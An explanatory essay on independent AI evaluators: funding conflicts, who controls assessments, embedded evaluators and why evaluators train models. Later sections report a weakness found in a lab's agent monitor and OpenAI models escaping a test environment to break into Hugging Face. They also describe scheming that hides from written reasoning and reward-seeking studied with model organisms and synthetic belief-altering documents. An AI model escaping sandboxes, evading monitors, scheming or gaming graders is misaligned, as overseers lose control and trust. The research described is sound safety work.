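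Apollo does charge for its work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules:

- Apollo does not accept work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It does not accept other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone considered to have a financial interest in an organisation must stay out of Apollo's evaluation of it.
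- Apollo does not accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

Apollo generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, at least until the field finds a better arrangement, and compares evaluators to other professionals who expect clients to pay them. METR, by contrast, treats independent funding as part of what makes its research accurate.

Apollo's rules deal well with the crudest conflicts by barring labs from paying extra for a good result or buying a stake in Apollo. But the published rules do not limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one client. Recusal also works only when the conflict belongs to an individual. If a single lab provided a third of Apollo's revenue, everyone at Apollo would have an interest in keeping that lab happy, so nobody without a conflict could take over the evaluation.

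### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's funding concerns Epoch AI and OpenAI. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, after working with more than 60 mathematicians, and reported that the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%.

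At about the same time, Epoch AI revealed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see most of the problems and solutions. This surprised many readers and some of the mathematicians who had written the problems.

A company that has the questions and answers to a test can train its model on them. It can also use them less blatantly, for example by testing several versions of the model and keeping the one that scores best. Outsiders had no way to rule out either possibility.

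Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, responded in January 2025 that the organisation had made a mistake and should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch AI had told some contributors that a lab was funding the work, but had not done so systematically or named the lab. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that it could check OpenAI's results independently.

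In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and measured about 10%, far below the score OpenAI had announced. The difference does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the December one, OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test, and the set of problems had changed. But Epoch AI published the lower score even though OpenAI was its client, which is some evidence that the payment had not bought a favourable result.

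Epoch AI has continued to work for OpenAI. In 2026 it audited FrontierMath's data for the company and worked on a verifier for a related set of open problems. Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, has also paid Epoch AI to test a mathematical assistant it developed on FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid for. Epoch AI now promises to disclose any industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data.

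OpenAI's access to FrontierMath's answers and the secrecy around its funding seem to have done more damage than the funding itself. The 25% score would have been just as hard to interpret if a charity had paid for the benchmark and OpenAI had still seen the answers. There would have been much less to complain about if OpenAI had paid openly and seen none of the benchmark.

### Chatbot Arena and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

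A dispute about Chatbot Arena in 2025 also involved privileged access. On Arena, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena calls each of these contests a battle. It then calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which takes account of how strong each opponent was. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400))

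where S_A and S_B are the two scores. A lead of 100 points therefore means that users should prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time, ignoring ties.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site to look for unreleased models that companies were testing under other names. They found 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Companies could test many variants without having to publish the scores of the ones they dropped.

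This matters because every score depends partly on luck. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the variants' true level, an advantage that a company submitting only one model doesn't get.

Singh and colleagues tried to estimate the benefit with a simulation and an experiment on the real site. The simulation showed large gains, but the paper reports their size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. For the experiment, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model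 scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

A further complaint was that providers received unequal amounts of data. Each battle gives a provider another real user prompt, which it may be able to use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in as many as 34% of all battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

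To see how much Arena data could help, they fine-tuned models on mixtures with different amounts of it. The win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Gains on other kinds of task were limited, which suggests that the model had mostly learned what Arena users like.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena correctly pointed out that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to shrink towards zero as new votes came in. The two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so LMArena considered the 17-point gap noise.

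It may well have been noise, but the objection still holds, because a company that can discard its unlucky scores benefits from noise, especially when there is a lot of it. LMArena's better argument is that fresh votes gradually correct a lucky score. This would make the distortion temporary, although a new model gets most of its publicity in its first few days.

The two sides also disagreed about the share of data that went to open models. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% and put the share at 40.9%. Much of the difference comes from what counts as open. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with open weights only, a total of 38.6%. LMArena also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It showed the best models more often to make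 the site better for users. ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so a gain there does not prove an equal gain on Arena.

In its first public replies, Arena stressed that it published scores only for models that companies had released. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed, saying the replies skipped the main issue, which was that a company could still test dozens of variants and publish only the winner. Arena later promised to state clearly that every provider could test several variants and to mark retired models. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score would be "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

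The critics also had an interest in the outcome, so their numbers deserve the same scrutiny as LMArena's. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they described as favoured, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing less often than expected. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Other authors came from universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and the paper disclosed Cohere's role.

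None of this required large fees, since the data end in April 2025 and Arena launched its paid evaluation service only that September. Singh and colleagues thought the problems might have built up gradually through concessions to large providers, which a popular leaderboard needs because users want to see the best-known models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, had already warned that models could overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Arena. Revenue from the paid service gives Arena another reason to please the same companies, but it can also fund more careful checks of the rankings.

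### The argument against "auditee pays"

When an assessed company chooses and pays its assessor, critics call the arrangement "auditee pays". The warning they most often cite is credit ratings. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to judge how safe the securities were. If one agency would not give the top rating, AAA, the bank could try another. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this rewarded lenient agencies with repeat business. Investors relied on the ratings, and when the housing market collapsed, many top-rated securities lost their value.

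Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

The comparison with AI is imperfect for now. Banks needed a rating to sell their products, but a lab can usually release a model without any outside evaluation, so it has less need to shop around for a lenient evaluator. This could change once audits become compulsory, as they will for large developers in Illinois from 2028, because a company that must buy an audit may want the cheapest one it can pass.

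In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment on pollution audits at several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment is better evidence than a single scandal, but it changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect was due to payment alone.

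Refusing payment does not fully solve the problem, because a lab can still choose among unpaid evaluators and replace one that has been too critical with another next time. The choice of evaluator may therefore matter at least as much as the fee.

### The case for commercial income

The main argument for charging is that evaluation needs to grow. Apollo expected demand for its research and evaluations to keep rising with AI capabilities, and thought a non-profit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. Even Koivula and Tlaie, who want to separate assessors from company money, say donations are unpredictable and insufficient. Arena's annualised revenue rose by $70 million in about six months, more than three times Epoch AI's largest grant, which gives some idea of what a market can provide.

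An evaluator with many customers can also be more independent than one with a single donor. If it had 200 clients, each providing 0.5% of its income, it could safely offend any one of them. This may be an argument for Apollo's monitoring product, which Apollo plans to sell first to companies that build or make heavy use of AI agents, and later to a broader market. Income from a bank or a software firm could replace fees from labs.

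But a business that uses coding agents will gladly buy a tool that stops them from deleting its database, and has much less reason to pay for research into whether a future model might deceive its developer. Apollo is betting that the two problems overlap enough for work on the first to help with the second. If they don't, a successful product could draw staff away from the research that Apollo created it to support. The mission seats are meant to guard against this, and Apollo has kept its research and product teams separate.

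Arena's revenue shows that companies will pay to learn which model people prefer, but it is weaker evidence that they would pay as much to learn that a model is dangerous, especially if they had built it.

### Pooled and compulsory funds

Several proposals would make AI companies pay for assessments without letting them choose the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a common fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels of about $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and select the assessors, who could work with the same company only for a set period. Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection system, which grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs set up to inspect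 and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make payment compulsory. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect fees and assign evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

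Parts of this plan have precedents. American public companies must pay fees that help fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors. Drug companies pay fees that help fund government reviews of their products. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to pay for a review by a "skilled person", and can choose that person itself.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Main weakness |
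|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | Assessed company | Assessed company | Rewards leniency |
| Donations | Donors | Evaluator and company, by agreement | Company can refuse access |
| Voluntary pool | AI companies together | The fund | Companies can stop paying |
| Compulsory fund | AI companies, by law | Fund administrator | Needs new laws and institutions |
| Insurer pays | Insurer | Insurer | Needs a working market in AI insurance |

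A voluntary pool is easier both to start and to abandon. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on user content, is one example. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, so the company cannot take that money back after a ruling it dislikes, but the board needs Meta to add more if it is to continue.

A compulsory fund would be harder to escape, but it would concentrate power in the administrator. An administrator with poor judgement about evaluation methods could spread the same mistake across the whole industry. The fund would also depend on a handful of very large companies, which might lobby together for lower fees and narrower tests. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, since an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. But they do not recommend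 any one payment model, because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

### Income as a test of what an organisation is

The source of an organisation's income is a poor guide to whether it evaluates models or develops them. The Allen Institute for AI is a non-profit that trains models, while Arena sells evaluations for profit and does not build the models it ranks. Apollo went from a non-profit project to a company with investors in January 2026, and it kept evaluating frontier models throughout. Classifying non-profits as evaluators and for-profit companies as developers would get the first two wrong and would have reclassified Apollo as a developer when it became a company.

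Income is much more useful for deciding how far to trust a particular result than for distinguishing evaluators from developers. Besides the organisation's total revenue, the reader needs to know how much came from the assessed company, what else that company provided, and whether it could switch to another evaluator after a bad report.

An organisation's accounts can help establish its function if they show what each payer bought. For example, an organisation might receive $6 million in donations, $3 million from one lab for evaluations and $1 million from another lab for fine-tuning a model. AI companies provide 40% of its income, which is a reason for caution when it reports on either lab, but only 10% of its income is payment for training models. The donations might fund evaluations, more training or both, so even these accounts don't show what 60% of its income pays for.

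## Who controls the assessment

The third criterion is control over what evaluators test, what they can see and what they may publish. This is separate from funding, because an AI company can pay nothing for an evaluation and still choose the questions, supply the model and edit the report. Developers have most of this control by default because they own the models. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers also largely decide who conducts the tests and how to interpret the results.

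The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm developers' own evaluations and safety claims, with added expertise and independence of method. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also set their own metrics and criteria. The choice of question matters because an accurate report can miss the main danger if nobody asked about it. For example, a lab might ask an evaluator whether its model refuses to write malicious software, and the evaluator might correctly report that it refuses 99% of such requests. That report would not cover what happens when a user splits the job into ten harmless-looking steps.

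### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote in 2025, sets minimum conditions for an independent third-party evaluation. Adan and colleagues describe requirements of five kinds:

- Technical access. Evaluators need at least open-ended query access, so that they can give the model whatever inputs they like. Ideally they can also examine its internal workings.
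- Computing power. They need enough to repeat tests, change them and explore unexpected results.
- Time. They need long enough for a thorough assessment.
- Analytic autonomy. They decide the scope of the evaluation, the methods and how to present the results.
- Transparency. They explain their methods, so that readers can judge the work.

Developers often give external evaluators too little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. METR's usual time-horizon test would have taken longer.

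AEF-1 requires enough access to assess the characteristics in question, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. They propose three levels. At the lowest, called "black-box" access, evaluators can see the model's inputs and outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. The middle level adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. At the highest level, evaluators can see all the internals and fine-tune the model. Evaluators also get more background information about the model at each higher level. METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI also gave it quite a lot of information.

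AEF-1 applies to a single evaluation, so an organisation can meet it in one project and fail it in the next. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report 16 days apart, on very different terms. The earlier one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything, but it made no redactions. The reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. The later review covered the section on automated research. METR had extensive internal data for it, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information.

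A company's right to veto publication is hard to reconcile with the evaluator's autonomy over how it presents results, even if the company never uses the veto. The October review would therefore probably fail this condition, which the November review came closer to meeting. Because METR carried out both reviews, an AEF-1 result is not a sound basis for labelling the organisation.

### AI Assurance Levels

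AEF-1 sets a minimum, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues use a four-step scale to grade how much confidence an audit can justify.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. This level is the near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to rely even less on the company's word, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their findings. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

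Suppose a lab claims to monitor every AI agent its staff use. An auditor at the lowest level might test the monitoring system on examples the lab provides. An auditor with more access could compare the system's records with the lab's own computer logs and look for agents the system missed. To reach the highest level, the auditor would also have to establish that the lab had not falsified the logs or hidden a group of computers.

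The levels also depend on control over time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, and they want conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. An auditor who loses access when the audit ends has no good way of knowing when those assumptions stop holding.

### PAAI and the division of control

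AEF-1 and the assurance levels both assume that an evaluator already has access. Adan and colleagues begin their PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) by asking whether an evaluator can get adequate access at all, on its own terms and for long enough.

Power over an assessment consists of design authority and infrastructure authority, and independence depends on who holds them. Design authority means deciding which harms to test for, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and model access that the evaluation needs. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources, including time limits and rights of renewal. Adequacy covers whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the setting where people will use the model.

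Separating the two kinds of authority gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the infrastructure | African projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | 5 |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | 3 |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs the tests | 0 |

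Adan and colleagues applied this to 12 African projects from November 2022 to December 2025, selected from more than 200 candidates. Three researchers coded each project separately and settled their disagreements afterwards. They treated a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource because the donor could not withdraw it at will during the funded period. Free credits from a technology company, in their coding, gave the evaluator partial control at best.

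Only two projects achieved high independence. Both controlled their design and infrastructure, and neither was expensive. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of grant-funded GPU time. SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text, had no outside funding and relied on university hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. IrokoBench, a much broader test of African languages, depended on five short-term sources of computing. Its team controlled the design but had no guaranteed way to repeat the tests when new models came out.

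In a study led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans, and ten of their clinicians and researchers became co-authors. But people elsewhere designed the evaluation and analysed the results. Money was not the obstacle in this case, since the whole study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card.

Control over design alone never gave a project more than partial independence. As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, the link between independence and infrastructure is partly true by definition, because PAAI counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The sample is also only 12 projects, two of which did not run any models. The framework is more useful for showing where control lies in a particular project than for proving a general law.

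Adan and colleagues looked at three joint tests by government AI institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some in the last one. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running models in any of them. Canada is rich, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. It may have chosen its role, which included translation and writing the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi.

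The division of work may have affected quality. In the July 2025 exercise, the automated judges were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but the lead institutes controlled the scoring. The records do not show that this arrangement caused the judges' errors.

### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes in unusual detail how an evaluator and four developers divided control of an assessment. The pilot study examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

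METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date and could comment on it but had no right to approve it. In response to their comments, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

Any company could leave the study silently before approving the use of its information. If five companies had joined and one had left after reading a damning private report, the public would have seen a report on four companies, with no sign that a fifth had taken part. The terms also allowed companies to redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR drew attention to a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting details that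 supported its main claims were left out without notice.

METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the study. This need was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR reluctant to contest redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

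Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is ordinary editing, but avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss, since a regulator might well want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards. The companies did not need editorial control to prevent these comparisons, because METR had considered their likely reactions in advance. A contract that gives the evaluator final editorial control therefore does not guarantee that the evaluator will use it freely.

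### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluation began on a small scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, which made the monitor much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

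In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI agreed to extra visits when the evaluators needed to clear up questions. The evaluators still could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

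In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

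Accenture was the first partner Anthropic announced for embedded evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Its staff will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

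Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025 and planned to have about 30,000 Accenture staff trained on Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients use the models it will now evaluate, and a serious finding against Claude could hurt its own sales. The arrangement seems to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an embedded evaluator and its host should have no other significant business together. Providing desks and laptops does not remove this conflict of interest. Accenture may still do competent work, and its experience of how businesses use AI could help it find problems that a research group would miss.

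### The dispute over publishing

In October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices. Press reports gave different impressions of how free they were. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that METR could publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. The two accounts are compatible, but redaction can have nearly the same effect as a veto if it covers most of the evidence.

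METR's assessment of how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic, published on 5 November, gave readers its estimates, but redactions hid most of the key evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team worked at the company for more than eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews with its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

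Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White called the material highly commercially sensitive, accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

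There is a real safety argument for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research might help everyone do so. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason contributed. Cotra objects more generally that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Other researchers cannot learn which kinds of evidence are good enough unless evaluators can show theirs.

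Kalkar and colleagues suggest a compromise. The company and an official oversight body would receive the full report, regulators and courts could see it when the company had to correct something, and the public would get a statement of the scope, result and limitations. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access to information. In the Anthropic case, someone besides Anthropic and METR could have checked the evidence, though the public still would not have seen it. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information and leave editorial control with the evaluators, who would publish a detailed report at least every three months.

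### Better access or capture?

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research argues for embedding partly because a model may learn to scheme during training, which means appearing to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming may increase during training and then disappear if the model stops writing down such thoughts or learns to express them innocently, so an evaluator who tests only the finished model might find nothing. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, researchers saw a related trait increase, as the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20%.

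Apollo therefore wants evaluators to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. It argues that this would add little burden because the tests can run alongside training without delaying the release. A lab could begin by running Apollo's tests itself.

This is a good argument for letting evaluators see more of the training process, but it does not fully establish that they have to work in the lab's offices, because a lab can provide checkpoints over the same kind of connection it uses for finished models. METR's discovery at Anthropic is better evidence for embedding, because it depended on knowing how the live monitoring system worked. Apollo also has an interest in this argument being accepted, since it is preparing to offer embedded evaluation.

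Kalkar and colleagues fear capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the interests of the companies it assesses. They see an early sign of this in the growing tendency to describe independent verifiers as "embedded" assessors. Independent evaluation already depends on the goodwill of a few developers, whose priorities shape the questions, methods and standards of evidence. Evaluators who work on those terms could become very good at answering a developer's questions about catastrophic risk while neglecting what a hospital or an employer needs to know before using a model. Many evaluators also share social circles and ideas about AI risk with lab staff, Kalkar and colleagues note, and embedding evaluators in labs is unlikely to weaken those ties.

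Charnock and colleagues accept that long-term proximity to a lab could threaten evaluators' independence. They suggest cooling-off periods, rotating evaluators, and having colleagues outside the lab review the evaluators' findings. They also point to established practice elsewhere, such as at American nuclear power plants, which each have at least two resident inspectors. However, nuclear inspectors have a regulator's legal powers, so a plant owner cannot end the arrangement after an unwelcome inspection, whereas an embedded AI evaluator is there because the company allows it.

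Apollo and Kalkar et al. could both be right, because embedding lets evaluators see more but can also make them more dependent on the company that lets them in. The benefits are therefore most secure if someone outside the company can enforce the terms of access. Kalkar et al. would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not get a better result by withholding information.

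### Does an evaluator without control stop being one?

An organisation that gives a developer some control over its assessment is usually still an evaluator, but a less independent one. In 2026 METR worked under at least four different sets of terms. OpenAI approved its text on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, while no company had the right to approve the Frontier Risk Report. If control determined what kind of organisation METR was, METR would have become a different kind several times in a year while doing much the same work.

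Having control also does not make an organisation a third-party evaluator. A product lab that tests its own model chooses the questions, owns or rents the computers and decides what to publish, so it has more control than any outsider. Adan and colleagues also apply PAAI to organisations that assess their own models. One of their examples of constrained independence is Lelapa AI, a South African company that trained and tested the language model InkubaLM. They treat independence from the developer as an additional consideration only when the developer and the evaluator are different organisations.

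An evaluator must still decide what to measure or what the results mean. The African hospitals in the Barcelona study supplied essential data but decided neither, so they were not evaluators. Running the tests is less essential. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* invited people to help governments or other auditors carry out evaluations that METR had designed, and designing them would still have been evaluation work.

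An evaluator needs to form its own judgement of the results and be able to report it to someone. METR met this condition even in 2023, when it could discuss GPT-4 with OpenAI but had no right to share its judgement with the public. If a developer wrote the questions, ran the tests and dictated the conclusions, the outside organisation would contribute only its name. An organisation can meet this condition, however, and still give the public almost nothing to rely on.

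## When training a model makes an organisation its developer

Some of the best-known evaluators sometimes train models as part of their work, so a rule that treated everyone who trains a model as a developer would reclassify them. The purpose of the training and what happens to the model afterwards are better guides to whether an organisation is a developer. The legal tests use different criteria. In the European Union, the test depends mainly on who places the model on the market, while in California and New York it depends mainly on who trained the model and how much computing power this took.

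### Why evaluators train models

An evaluator may train a model to bring out abilities that a test would otherwise miss. For example, a model may refuse questions about dangerous viruses that it knows how to answer. Fine-tuning it on examples of willing answers can remove most of the refusals, so that the test measures what the model knows. ARC lacked the access to do this with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI did it to its own open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, training versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that they still fell short of its o3 model. But the extra training may also teach the model something new. If the examples contain a lot of virology, a better score does not prove that the original model knew the subject.

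Evaluators also train models to have a known flaw. Researchers call these "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Evaluators need to try a test for deception on a model known to deceive to find out whether the test works. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b. They trained one to please its grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then checked whether their new test could distinguish between them.

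Graders, which score a model's answers, and monitors, which watch for bad behaviour, can require training too. An evaluator can often instruct an existing model to do these jobs, but sometimes it trains a linear probe, a very small model that recognises patterns in a larger model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe recent examples from a developer, Anthropic, which used linear probes on Claude Fable 5 and found that the model represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on. An evaluator with access to a model's internals could do the same. A linear probe cannot write text or answer questions, so it is much closer to a measuring instrument than to a product.

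Finally, an organisation may do contract training, which means training a model for a client. Scale AI has done this as well as running leaderboards, and in 2023 OpenAI named it the preferred partner for companies that wanted to fine-tune GPT-3.5. There is no well-known recent case of a specialist evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research doing contract training. It differs from the other kinds of training because the model leaves the organisation and somebody else uses it. However, a monitor that an evaluator trained for its own tests also becomes a product if the evaluator later sells it to banks, even though its weights have not changed.

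### How Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, who worked at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that instead, which is called reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them.

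Reading the model's written reasoning is of limited help in detecting reward-seeking. In tests for this behaviour, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases but reasoned explicitly about the grader in only 30–32%, so some of those actions came without any such reasoning.

The two kinds of model should behave differently when they believe that their grader and their developer want different things. A prompt can tell a model that this is so, but a capable model may not believe it or may realise that it is being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such prompt as a test and wrote its code in the users' style instead of the grader's.

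The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents. They first described an imaginary world, such as one in which OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to code in a certain style. A language model broke the description down into separate facts and expanded these into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, totalling roughly 10 million tokens. The researchers made sure the documents described only what the grader or someone else preferred, not how AI models behaved, because the models being fine-tuned might otherwise simply have copied that behaviour.

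At first they changed one belief at a time, which did not work. In one case, the model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned about a fictional EU law on coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. To prevent this, the final method set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred style f and the developer preferred the opposite, while a second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking was then

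gap = R(grader prefers f, developer prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, developer prefers f)

where R is the share of answers in style f. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

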